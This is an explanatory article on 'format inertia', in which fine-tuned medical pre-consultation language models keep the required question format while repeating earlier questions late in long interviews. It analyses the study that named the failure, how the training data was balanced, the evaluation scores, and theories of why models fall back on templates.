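# Fine-tuned language models that keep the format and repeat the content

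## What does the failure look like?

Format inertia is a failure of fine-tuned language models, which are models trained further for a particular job. When a conversation reaches a situation that was rare in that training, the model keeps producing output in exactly the required format but only repeats earlier material. *Format Inertia* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) described and named the failure in models that interview patients before a medical appointment. Most of the direct evidence still comes from that study.

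The task is pre-consultation, in which software collects the history of a patient's complaint for the doctor before the visit. In each turn, the model generates a question with a short list of options, and the patient picks one. In one of the study's examples, the patient has a headache. The model's question at turn 4 is "When did you start feeling sick?", and the patient answers it. Over the next few turns, the patient describes where the pain is, what it feels like and what other symptoms came with it. The model's question at turn 10 is "When did the symptoms start?", with four options: today, yesterday, a few days ago, or more than a week ago.

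Nothing is wrong with the wording of the turn-10 question. Lim and colleagues print the same question, with the same four options, elsewhere in their paper as an example of output that correctly follows a format rule. It fails at turn 10 only because of what the patient had already said. Their example of a useful question, from turn 5 of a headache interview, is whether anything changed before the headache began, such as stress, sleep or diet. The only options are yes and no, but either answer would add new information.

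Lim and colleagues describe these examples as based on their evaluation data "or similar scenarios", so the headache interview may be an illustration and not a transcript. They also describe a case from a working product, VDoc, a pre-consultation service run by their employer, the Korean company AITRICS. In VentureSquare's *Vdoc, participating in 'KIMES 2025'* (2025), a company representative presented fewer duplicate questions as one of the service's benefits. In one VDoc consultation, complex symptoms stretched the interview to 15 turns. After turn 8, the model began asking variations of its earlier questions about when the symptoms began and where the pain was, although the patient had already answered them fully.

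That is a single consultation, and Lim and colleagues don't report how often the failure happened or which data the deployed model was trained on. If it was trained on the interview corpus from their experiments, the timing fits, because those interviews ran from 4 to 12 turns and only about 12% went past turn 8.

### A definition in four marks

Lim and colleagues define format inertia as a tendency to rely too much on previously generated question patterns when a model meets uncertainty in long dialogues of a kind it rarely saw in training. This definition has a cause folded into it, the model's uncertainty, and the cause is much harder to establish than the behaviour. A purely descriptive version has four marks:

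1. The output still satisfies every format rule.
2. The output adds no new content. In an interview, this means the answer will tell the doctor nothing that the patient has not already said.
3. The output resembles the model's own earlier turns, in wording or in meaning.
4. The failure appears where training examples were rare. In the medical study, that was the late part of long interviews.

Anyone with a transcript can check the format, the missing content and the resemblance, but checking rarity takes knowledge of the training data. Without that knowledge, a repeated question can't be identified as format inertia, because plenty of models repeat questions. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested current general-purpose models in simulated online consultations and recorded how many consultations contained an unnecessary repeat. The share was about 2% for the best models, including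 GPT-6 Astra, and rose to about 13% for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, which also asked roughly twice as many questions as GPT-6 Astra and so had more chances to repeat one. These figures aren't linked to what was rare in any model's training, so they provide a background rate rather than observed cases of format inertia.

Some developers guard against repeats directly. The prompt in *ProbMedTOD* (2026), a system for taking patient histories, includes a running list of the questions already asked and forbids repeating them, even reworded. The experimental prompt in the VDoc paper had no such list, but it did instruct the model to generate only questions that effectively collect medically useful information. A second question about onset does not meet that requirement.

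### How a model produces its next question

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In the book's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To generate text, the program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

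The model's own output becomes part of its input. By turn 10 of an interview, the input contains the instructions, nine questions the model wrote and nine answers from the patient. The patient's answer at turn 4 about when the headache began is there only as text, and the generation procedure keeps no separate list of topics covered. Whether that answer makes the model less likely to ask about onset again depends entirely on what the model has learned to do with such text.

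A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into picking each token. The model first computes a score s(w) for every candidate token w, and the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture gives the rule that turns scores into probabilities at temperature T:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T), with the sum running over all candidate tokens v.

If the textbook's numbers are for T = 1, "all" is 1.33 times as likely as "the" at that temperature. Halving the temperature squares that ratio, to about 1.78, and doubling it takes the square root, about 1.15. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates. If the opening of a stale question is the most likely continuation at turn 10, a low temperature makes it nearly certain, while a high one gives every alternative,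 including the bad ones, a better chance.

The probabilities themselves come from training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the training on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. The procedure is the same one applied to a smaller and better dataset, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains. For an input x and a desired output made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the model to increase

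Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

the total log-probability of the desired output, token by token. In the medical study x was the interview so far, and the desired output was the question that a doctor had actually asked next.

Models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. The examples can help even when their answers are wrong, and Jurafsky and Martin write that their main benefit seems to be showing the task and the output format.

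### Why the format can hold while the content fails

In Lim and colleagues' study, the format rules required the model to write only in Korean, lay out the question and options in YAML (a plain-text layout with labelled fields), give two to five options, never offer "Other", and use a polite Korean ending for the question. These rules are the same at turn 1 and turn 12, and for a headache and a cough. A short program can check whether a turn follows them without reading the rest of the interview.

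No such program can check whether a question is worth asking, because that depends on everything said so far. Even if every interview opened with the same nine questions, each with three options, patients could give 19,683 (3^9) different sequences of answers before turn 10, and a good tenth question after one sequence may be useless after another.

The training data reflect this imbalance. The study's full corpus held about 8,000 interviews with some 48,000 questions, which give a model tens of thousands of examples of the house format. Only 536 of the interviews reached a tenth question, so the model has just a few hundred examples of what to ask someone who has already answered nine.

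The training objective doesn't correct for this because it has no term for whether a question is new. Suppose the doctor at turn 10 asked about family history and the model predicts a question about onset. Training penalises the model on the tokens where the two questions differ, but not on the field labels, the dashes before the options and the polite ending, which are the same in both. With enough late-interview examples, the differing tokens would still teach the model what to ask, but the corpus has too few.

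This argument shows how a model could learn one of the two skills without the other. It doesn't show that this happens, or that a model trained on too few examples will repeat itself rather than ask something irrelevant. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) notes a similar problem in reasoning tasks, where supervised fine-tuning can teach answer formatting and a step-by-step style but lead to superficial imitation or memorization rather than independent reasoning. The conversation itself may also add to the problem. By turn 10, the prompt contains nine well-formed questions, which look much like the in-context examples that convey format better than they convey answers.

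### Failures and names that are easy to confuse with it

Several better-known failures can look similar. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability caused by training on something else. In a decoding loop, the model gets stuck repeating the same string of tokens, whereas a model with format inertia finishes each question properly and waits for the reply. Mode collapse is a loss of variety across separate answers to the same request, so it is visible only when comparing many conversations. Models also tend to get worse overall as conversations grow longer. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) tested five models on real patients' follow-up questions, and wrong answers roughly tripled by the third turn.

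Lim and colleagues discuss the last of these, which they call "context rot". In their view, context rot degrades everything at once, whereas format inertia is deceptive because the format stays good while the questions become less useful. Anyone who monitors only the format will miss the decline.

The name is about a year old and not yet standard. Lim and colleagues introduced it in the industry track of a computational linguistics conference in November 2025, and other researchers have used "inertia" for related behaviour. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes "conversational inertia" as a model's tendency to imitate its own earlier turns as if they were examples to follow. That definition covers the resemblance between turns but not rare training data. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues use "contextual inertia" for the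 tendency of an answer to stick to the response just before it. In most of the cases that GPT-4o rated for that paper, the final answer stuck strongly to the previous response, and the quality of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference.

Other terms are less closely related. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) uses "conversational persistence" to describe how behaviour such as refusing or hallucinating carries over from one turn to the next. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) applies the term "inertia bias" to research agents, which search for information and decide what to do with the results. Most of the models tested were better at recognising that they needed to search again when the results were presented as neutral material than when the same results were presented as the product of their own search.

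"Format fixation", described in *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025), is the term most likely to mislead. In that paper, a model with a history full of logs in JSON, a data format, went back to writing JSON when its instructions called for a table. A format checker would have caught that error at once, but it would have passed the second question about when the headache started.

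## What did the study that named it find?

Lim and colleagues tested one suspected cause of format inertia, the mix of short and long interviews in the training data. They fine-tuned the same models on different mixes, had each model interview simulated patients, and scored its questions. Training on mostly short interviews made the models much better at following the format and slightly worse at asking useful questions. Training on an even mix of lengths improved both.

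### How the experiment worked

Forty licensed doctors created the training data on an online platform by interviewing a language model that played the patient. The paper's table of interview lengths adds up to 8,006 interviews. About 69% of them ended by turn 6, and only 111 reached turn 12.

The researchers made three training sets from this corpus:

- The skewed 8,000 set is the whole corpus.
- The skewed 1,000 set is a random sample with the same mix of lengths.
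- The uniform set has 999 interviews, 111 of each length from 4 to 12 turns.

The researchers built the uniform set by grouping the interviews by length and randomly drawing as many from each group as the smallest group contained. This required no new data, but it discarded seven-eighths of the interviews.

They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on all three sets. One was Google's Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the other was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion. They also trained the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-3 on the skewed and uniform data. Each run made three passes over its training set using QLoRA, a method that uses less memory because it leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added parameters.

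For the test, medical professionals prepared 100 patient profiles. OpenAI's o4-mini played the patient and saw the whole profile, while the model under test saw only a short summary. In the paper's example, the summary describes a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough and unintended weight loss, and gives the rough duration and location of his symptoms. The full profile adds that he has tuberculosis, sweats at night, coughs most in the morning, works in construction and lives in crowded housing. The model under test had to ask questions to learn such details, other than the diagnosis.

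Lim and colleagues then calculated two scores, which they abbreviate as FCSR and TCSR:

format score = turns that satisfy all five format rules / all evaluated turns

content score = turns that draw out new diagnostic information / all evaluated turns

A program checked the format rules, and another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the content. It received the conversation so far and the new question with its options, wrote a short explanation, and answered true or false.

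### Better format, worse questions

| Model | Training set | Format score | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | none (starting model) | 0.361 | 0.872 |
| | skewed 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.824 |
| | skewed 8,000 | 0.966 | 0.811 |
| | uniform | 0.967 | 0.891 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | none (starting model) | 0.363 | 0.783 |
| | skewed 1,000 | 0.922 | 0.746 |
| | skewed 8,000 | 0.914 | 0.737 |
| | uniform | 0.927 | 0.812 |
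| Gemma-3 12B | none (starting model) | 0.577 | 0.880 |
| | skewed | 0.972 | 0.843 |
| | uniform | 0.976 | 0.896 |
| Gemma-3 27B | none (starting model) | 0.863 | 0.884 |
| | skewed | 0.963 | 0.853 |
| | uniform | 0.964 | 0.901 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | none | 0.906 | 0.880 |

(Lim and colleagues don't give the size of the skewed set for the 12B and 27B models. It is probably 1,000, because the 4B row in the same table repeats the result for that set.)

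Fine-tuning on any of the sets taught the small models the format. Gemma-3 4B satisfied every format rule on 36% of turns before training and on at least 96% afterwards. In all four models, the content score fell after training on skewed data and rose slightly after training on the uniform set. The two models that were also trained on eight times as much skewed data scored about a point lower than they had with 1,000 interviews.

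The content score fell by between 3 and 5 percentage points, though Lim and colleagues call these "sharp drops". For Gemma-3 4B, the 4.8-point drop amounts to a little over one extra wasted question for every two 12-turn interviews. The drop shrinks as the model grows, to 3.7 points at 12B and 3.1 at 27B.

Format inertia requires correct format and useless content in the same question. The paper doesn't report how often the two occurred together, but the separate scores set limits on that share. After training on the skewed 1,000 set, Gemma-3 4B failed on content in 17.6% of turns and on format in 4.0%. Even if every format failure was also a content failure, at least 13.6% of turns had correct format and useless content. The starting model's share can't exceed 12.8%, its total rate of content failures, so the combination became more common in this model. For Qwen2.5, the share was between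 17.6% and 25.4% after skewed training and at most 21.7% before, so the scores don't show whether the combination became more common.

Some of the drop in content from the starting model may also come from following the format rules. Before training, Gemma-3 4B broke at least one rule on 64% of turns. One rule limits a question to five options, and a question with eight may well draw out more information. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) even counts each option the patient leaves unselected as a separate piece of information, because the absence of a symptom also helps with diagnosis. Following the rules is probably not the whole explanation, since Gemma-3 27B already followed every rule on 86% of turns before training and still lost 3.1 points. It also can't explain the gap between skewed and uniform training, because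 the format scores after the two are almost identical.

### Are the questions really repeats?

A low content score isn't proof of repetition. A question about something new but irrelevant would fail as well. To look for repetition directly, Lim and colleagues compared each question with every earlier question in the same interview and kept the highest similarity:

r(t) = max sim(qₜ, qⱼ), taken over all earlier turns j < t.

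The study used two measures of similarity. Jaccard similarity is the number of words two questions share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. The headache questions from the previous section, "When did you start feeling sick?" and "When did the symptoms start?", share three of eight distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity in English is 0.375, which is fairly low for two questions that ask for the same fact. Cosine similarity can detect such paraphrases because it compares numerical representations of what the questions mean.

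In the models trained on skewed data, both measures rose as the interview went on. In the paper's opening example, the question at turn 10 reuses the pattern of the one at turn 2, and the question at turn 12 is identical to the one at turn 11.

Some rise in similarity would be expected even without any change in behaviour, because a question at turn 2 is compared with one earlier question and a question at turn 12 with eleven, and the highest of eleven scores tends to be higher than a single score. The same applies to the starting model, but its similarity showed no such upward trend. This difference between the models is the best evidence in the study that skewed training produces repetition and not some other kind of bad question.

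The graph has no curve for the uniform set, though. The content scores show that models trained on that set asked more useful questions, but we can only infer that they also repeated themselves less. Rebalancing might have helped in another way, such as by making their questions more relevant from the start.

### Does the amount of late material matter, or its share?

Lim and colleagues blame "limited exposure" to long dialogues. Their own table of interview lengths makes that explanation harder to accept as it stands.

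The skewed 8,000 set is the full corpus, so it contains every interview in the uniform set, including all 111 of the longest ones, plus about 7,000 others. Models trained on it still did worse than those trained on the uniform set, by 8.0 points for Gemma-3 4B and 7.5 points for Qwen2.5.

The amount of late material can be worked out from the table. An interview of 10 turns contains one question at position 10 or later, an interview of 11 turns contains two, and an interview of 12 turns contains three. The full corpus has 260, 165 and 111 interviews of these lengths, so the number of late questions is

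260 × 1 + 165 × 2 + 111 × 3 = 923,

out of 48,422 questions in total. In the uniform set, which has 111 interviews of each length, it is

111 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 666,

out of 7,992. The figures for the skewed 1,000 set are estimates, on the assumption that the sample matched the corpus exactly.

| | Skewed 1,000 | Skewed 8,000 | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews of 10 or more turns | about 67 | 536 | 333 |
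| Questions at turn 10 or later | about 115 | 923 | 666 |
| Their share of all questions | 1.9% | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| Content score, Gemma-3 4B | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.891 |
| Content score, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.746 | 0.737 | 0.812 |

Lim and colleagues do not report these exposure figures, which are calculated from the published table. The content scores follow the share of late questions rather than the number. The two skewed sets have the same share and similar scores, although one has eight times as many late questions as the other. The skewed 8,000 set has the most late questions, but the uniform set gave the best scores. The uniform set has fewer late questions than the full corpus but more than four times the share.

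This fits how fine-tuning works. Every question in the training set adjusts the same weights, and in the skewed sets about 98% of those adjustments come from the first nine turns. Adding more interviews in the same proportions doesn't change that share.

Three training sets aren't enough to rule out other explanations, however. Every run used the same number of passes and the same batch size, so training on the skewed 8,000 set took six to eight times as many weight updates as training on the uniform set. Suppose that late examples help in proportion to their number, but each update slightly reduces the starting model's skill at asking questions. The skewed 1,000 set would then do badly because it has too few late examples, and the skewed 8,000 set because of too much training. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the 666 late questions and the number of updates fixed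 while varying the number of short interviews.

### Rare turns are also late turns

Lim and colleagues also plot how often a model trained on skewed data fails on content at turns 4 to 12, next to how common each length was in the training data. They report that failures rise as training examples become rarer, and take this to confirm that limited exposure causes the failures.

Later turns are also rarer in this corpus. All 8,006 interviews have a turn 4, but only 2,456 have a turn 7 and 111 have a turn 12. Anything that makes questions worse as an interview goes on would produce the same graph.

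The most obvious possible explanation is that the model has less left to ask. The example profile in the paper has about a dozen clinical entries, and the summary already covers the location and duration of the symptoms. A model that asked about one remaining entry per turn would run out at around turn 10. This estimate is rough because a single entry can hold several facts and a patient's "no" can also be informative.

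*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on both sides. In the study, 15 language models interviewed simulated patients for up to 20 turns and then gave a diagnosis. Accuracy usually stopped improving after 6 to 12 turns, so late questions were generally worth less. But the models still had plenty left to ask, and they had trouble finding the questions that mattered. Each patient's record had 24 slots for clinical details, and on average the models filled only 10% to 37% of them.

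The difficulty of late questions can't by itself explain the main result. All the models interviewed patients from the same 100 profiles, so whatever makes late questions hard should also affect the model trained on the uniform set, yet that model scored higher. If rebalancing works for the reason Lim and colleagues give, most of the gain should be in the last few turns. They don't report the uniform model's failures turn by turn, so we can't tell from their data whether it is.

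The failure-rate axis on the published graph ends at 5%, yet the models trained on skewed data failed on between 14.7% and 26.3% of turns overall. If the rate was below 5% at every turn from 4 to 12, most of the failures must have happened in the first three turns, the opposite of what the paper argues. The axis may show the failures at each position as a share of all turns, but the paper doesn't explain the axis.

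### What else changed along with length?

The uniform set differs from the skewed 1,000 set in more than its mix of lengths. Its interviews average 8 turns instead of 6, so it contains about a third more questions. Its cases are probably harder too, since Lim and colleagues say that longer interviews typically involve patients who need more complex history-taking. They present the broader range of cases as a benefit of rebalancing, and it may be, but it also means the improvement could come from the kind of patient rather than the length of the conversation.

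A simple control for this would be to cut off each of the long, difficult interviews at turn 6 and train a model on the shortened versions. If it did as well as the model trained on the uniform set, the cases would explain the result. Lim and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and they list the diversity of dialogue scenarios among the factors that future work should examine.

Research on other kinds of conversation suggests that content is a plausible explanation. Li, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 conversations chosen from a larger collection. They selected for variety across conversations and, within each conversation, for answers that stay on topic and introduce something new. Models trained on this selection ranked well ahead of models trained on the whole collection, and their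 advantage was clearest after the tenth turn. Training on a random selection of the same size gave no consistent advantage, since one model ranked somewhat lower than with the whole collection and the other ranked somewhat higher.

The medical study found a similar pattern. Shrinking the skewed set from 8,000 interviews to 1,000 made little difference, while changing its composition made a large one. But Li and colleagues didn't select by length. Long interviews in the medical corpus may likewise have helped because each one moves on to something new many times.

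### How reliable is the content score?

GPT-4.1-mini was both the judge and one of the models compared. It gave itself a content score of 0.880, so Gemma-3 4B's slightly higher score after uniform training means little. The main comparison, between versions of Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, doesn't involve self-grading.

To check the judge, two medical experts assessed 240 samples using the same criterion. Lim and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

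κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If about 85% of the samples were good questions, two raters would agree on 74.5% of the samples by chance. A kappa of 0.81 would then mean they actually agreed on about 95%.

It isn't clear which raters the kappa of 0.8091 compares. The paper introduces it as inter-rater agreement right after describing the two experts, which suggests that it measures how well they agreed with each other. That would show that the criterion is clear enough for people to apply consistently, but not that GPT-4.1-mini applies it correctly. The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.8129, which it describes as a comparison between human and model assessments. With true-or-false ratings, kappa and rank correlation are nearly equal when they are calculated from the same pair of raters, so both numbers may describe the same comparison, either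 between the two experts or between humans and the model. The limitations section doesn't settle which, because it lists a systematic comparison of the judge with human experts as future work.

Even if the judge agreed closely with the experts, it would be unclear whether a higher score meant a better diagnosis. Seo and colleagues, a group from the same company with several of the same members, found that longer interviews gathered more relevant history without improving the diagnosis. In one of their cases, a model had enough information after five turns for a correct diagnosis of acute kidney injury. A sixth question established that the pain was severe, and the diagnosis wrongly changed to a urinary stone. That question would probably count as a success under Lim and colleagues' criterion because it drew out new and relevant information.

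### Could the differences be chance?

Lim and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, random seeds or significance tests, and they don't say how many turns they scored. If every test interview ran to 12 turns, each score would be based on 1,200 questions. Assuming those questions are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two scores would be about 3 percentage points.

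By that standard, the 6.7-point gap between uniform and skewed training in Gemma-3 4B is much too large to be sampling noise. Its 4.8-point drop after skewed training is also outside the margin, while the drops in the other three models are close to it. Noise could easily explain the 1.3-point difference between the skewed 1,000 and 8,000 sets, and the uniform set's 1.9-point gain over the starting model. The claim that more skewed data makes things worse is therefore weak. It is safer to say that more skewed data didn't help, which is enough for the argument about share.

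The real margin of error is probably wider, because questions from the same interview aren't independent and a second training run might have turned out differently. But the ordering is the same in all four models, with uniform training first, the starting model second and skewed training last. This agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations because the models shared the same test profiles and judge.

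The paper also doesn't report the temperature used for the models under test. At a low temperature, a model would almost always produce a stale question even if it were only slightly more probable than a better one, so part of the measured repetition could depend on this setting. Seo and colleagues did report using a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed.

### Has anyone repeated the study?

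There appears to be no published replication as of early December 2026. Several papers from this year come near the question without testing it.

The study by Seo and colleagues is closest in subject. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 3,000 pre-consultation dialogues that language models generated and clinical experts reviewed. The fine-tuned models gathered more of the information that diagnostic guidelines call for, and the 7B and 32B versions matched or beat GPT-4.1 on some measures. So fine-tuning on medical interviews doesn't have to make a model's questions worse. But their main comparison used five-turn interviews, which end well before the repetition in VDoc began.

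The closest evidence on the role of conversation length comes from *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026), which studied general chat. Graf and colleagues compared a model's answer at the end of a conversation with its answer to the same request on its own, so that a score of 50% means the conversation did no harm. A fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, scored 30.1%. After further training with 10,000 synthetic conversations of two to eight turns, it scored 42.9%. In a separate comparison, training on multi-turn data improved the answers at every turn and reduced their decline over longer conversations. This supports the idea that models need long conversations in their training data. However, Graf and colleagues didn't measure repetition, and they added new data, whereas Lim and colleagues only changed the proportions of what they had. The additional fine-tuning also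 lowered the model's score from 81.3 to 76.7 on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark that Lim and colleagues adapted for their format score. The medical study found no such drop.

Other researchers have built measures that a replication could use. *MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each question reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis, which gives more detail than a true-or-false verdict. Real online consultations averaged 0.28 on this measure, and the best of the 19 models tested, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 0.04. Zhu and colleagues count a question as redundant only if an earlier turn had already clearly answered it, which is a narrower test for repetition than the content score. Both groups tested existing models and did not compare any model before and after fine-tuning.

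## Why would an uncertain model fall back on a template?

Lim and colleagues attribute format inertia to uncertainty, but they don't report measuring how uncertain their models were. Uncertainty alone wouldn't explain the repeats, because a model with no clear best question at turn 10 could just as well generate a new but irrelevant one.

Something else must make the model repeat an old question instead of asking a new one, and three lines of research suggest what it could be. All three deal with fallbacks, which are what a model produces when it lacks the knowledge for a good specific answer. In the medical case, the fallback would be a template, a reusable question form that suits almost any interview. None of these researchers tested format inertia, so applying their explanations to it is an inference.

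### A blind guess learned in training

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied questions that need knowledge the model didn't get from pretraining. They call these questions unfamiliar. When unfamiliar examples turn up in fine-tuning, the model has trouble learning the right answer to each one, but it can still lower its training loss by learning what kind of answer such examples tend to have. The best it can do without using the question at all is

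P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples,

where sᵢ is the target answer of example i and L is the loss. The question itself appears nowhere in the sum. In supervised fine-tuning, the solution is simply the mix of answers found in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call it an intelligent "blind guess", and their hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model returns to it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

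They tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two versions of the data. In both versions, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first version, but were half B and half C in the second. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter and the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C, whichever letter was correct.

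A similar experiment used trivia questions. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. A control model was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but not specifically for unfamiliar questions, and its use of the phrase didn't depend on how familiar the test question was. The fallback therefore depends on which training examples contain the phrase, not only on how many do.

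Rewards can also determine what a model falls back on. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own answers, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options then earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also carried a 3-point penalty, but declined when there was no penalty for doing so.

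The late turns are the obvious candidates for unfamiliar examples in the interview corpus. If they are the unfamiliar ones, the model's blind guess would be the mix of questions that doctors asked late in long interviews, and greedy decoding would keep producing the most common one. This fits the identical questions at turns 11 and 12 in Lim and colleagues' opening example. It doesn't fit the headache case, because questions about when symptoms began mostly come early in an interview.

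There is also a more basic reason Kang and colleagues' results may not apply to long interviews: they studied gaps in what the model knew from pretraining. They deliberately set aside inputs outside the fine-tuning data, where they say models tend to produce nonsense. Long interviews were rare in the fine-tuning data, but the starting models don't seem to have lacked the knowledge to conduct them, since they scored higher on content than they did after skewed training.

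*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with the same lead author, is closer to the medical case. When networks were given inputs increasingly unlike their training data, their predictions moved toward what the paper calls the optimal constant solution, which has the same formula as the blind guess except that the sum runs over the whole training set. For an interview model, this would be the mix of all the questions doctors asked at any turn, and basic questions about onset and location would probably be among the most common.

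Kang and colleagues also proposed a mechanism for the drift. In their image networks, unusual inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers. The output then came mostly from the network's biases, which are terms added at each layer that don't depend on the input. The drift appeared across eight datasets, though not for adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network. But these networks classified things or predicted numbers, and only one dataset was text. It is unknown whether a long interview weakens the signal in a language model in the same way.

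Later work supports parts of the idea. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with attributes such as a university and a field of study, taught a small model about some of them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about these attributes. When every training question about one attribute concerned people the model had not been taught about, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it had been taught about. The model also gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. Including some people it had been taught about in these questions limited the harm.

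In an interview, a model with the same problem would respond more to how late turns usually look than to what the patient had said, so its questions would be more generic. However, Dang and colleagues didn't check whether the wrong answers converged on one default, so their result supports the claim that the model loses attention to the input but not the claim that it then guesses blindly.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), the model learned the question-and-answer format in the first one or two passes over the data, when its accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model started to absorb new facts, but it stayed stable when the researchers left the new facts out. A model can therefore learn the format early and lose content later in the same training run.

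Uncertainty doesn't always trigger a fallback, though. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 402 wrongly and refused 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The model never refused questions about obscure older facts, even though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. So it seems to have learned to refuse in response to a cue in the question rather than its own lack of knowledge. An interview model may likewise have learned to fall back on a template in response to some surface feature of late turns rather than to uncertainty.

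### An easy step beside a hard one

A model that is guessing blindly spreads probability over many possible answers, and most of that probability could fall on good new questions. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how one option with a minority of the probability can still be chosen every time. The paper studies reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer and sometimes repeat the same passage until they run out of space.

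Their Proposition 3.1 describes a learner facing n equally common kinds of situation. Each kind has its own correct action, which is hard to learn, and one easy action is available in all of them. In the training data, the easy action follows with probability p and the correct one with probability 1 − p. If the learner can't tell the situations apart, the probabilities that best fit the training data are

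P(easy action) = p, and P(each hard action) = (1 − p)/n.

The proof is a counting argument. A learner that ignores the situation does best by giving each action a probability equal to its overall frequency. The easy action occurs in every kind of situation, so it keeps its full probability. Each hard action occurs in only one of the n kinds, so its probability shrinks as n grows.

Suppose that at turn 10 the template has a probability of 0.1 in the training data, and the question that suits the patient has the other 0.9. If the model can't tell which of 20 questions suits the patient, it gives each a probability of 0.9/20 = 0.045. The template is then the most likely single question, so greedy decoding always picks it, even though the other questions together have 90% of the probability. In general, if the template has probability p and the rest is split evenly among n other questions, the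 template is the most likely question when p > (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.1, this happens when there are more than 9 other questions.

Lowering the temperature makes the template more likely. Suppose the template has a probability of 10% and 20 alternatives have 4.5% each. At temperature 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling, so the template's share rises to 0.01/(0.01 + 20 × 0.002025), or about 20%.

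| Temperature | Template | Each other question | All 20 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.5% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 2.3% | 45% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These numbers are for choosing a whole question at once, but a language model picks one token at a time. If all 20 questions began with "Do you", those words would have a combined probability of 0.9, and greedy decoding would start with them instead of the template. The template wins only if the other questions diverge early enough that no shared opening is more probable than it is. Medical questions can open in many ways, but many of them share openings, so the real threshold could be much higher than 9.

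The proposition is a special case of the blind guess. A learner that ignores its input and fits the training data as well as possible ends up reproducing the overall mix of answers in that data, which is what Kang and colleagues' formula gives. Pipis and colleagues add that the confusion can come from causes other than missing knowledge, such as a small model or a task the model learns poorly, and that at low temperature a model picks a slightly favored answer almost every time.

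To test whether real networks behave this way, researchers trained a transformer with 85 million parameters to find its way through small maps. Each map has a start, a junction with five branches, and a goal at the end of one branch. At each step, the walks in the training data moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The only hard step is choosing the branch. A model that can't tell the branches apart gives each one a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, less than the 0.3 for jumping back.

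With greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal on 5.48% of the maps, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded on 20%. With shorter branches, the model learned which one to take and stopped looping, although the jump back was just as common in the training data. An easy way back therefore causes looping only if the way forward is also hard to learn.

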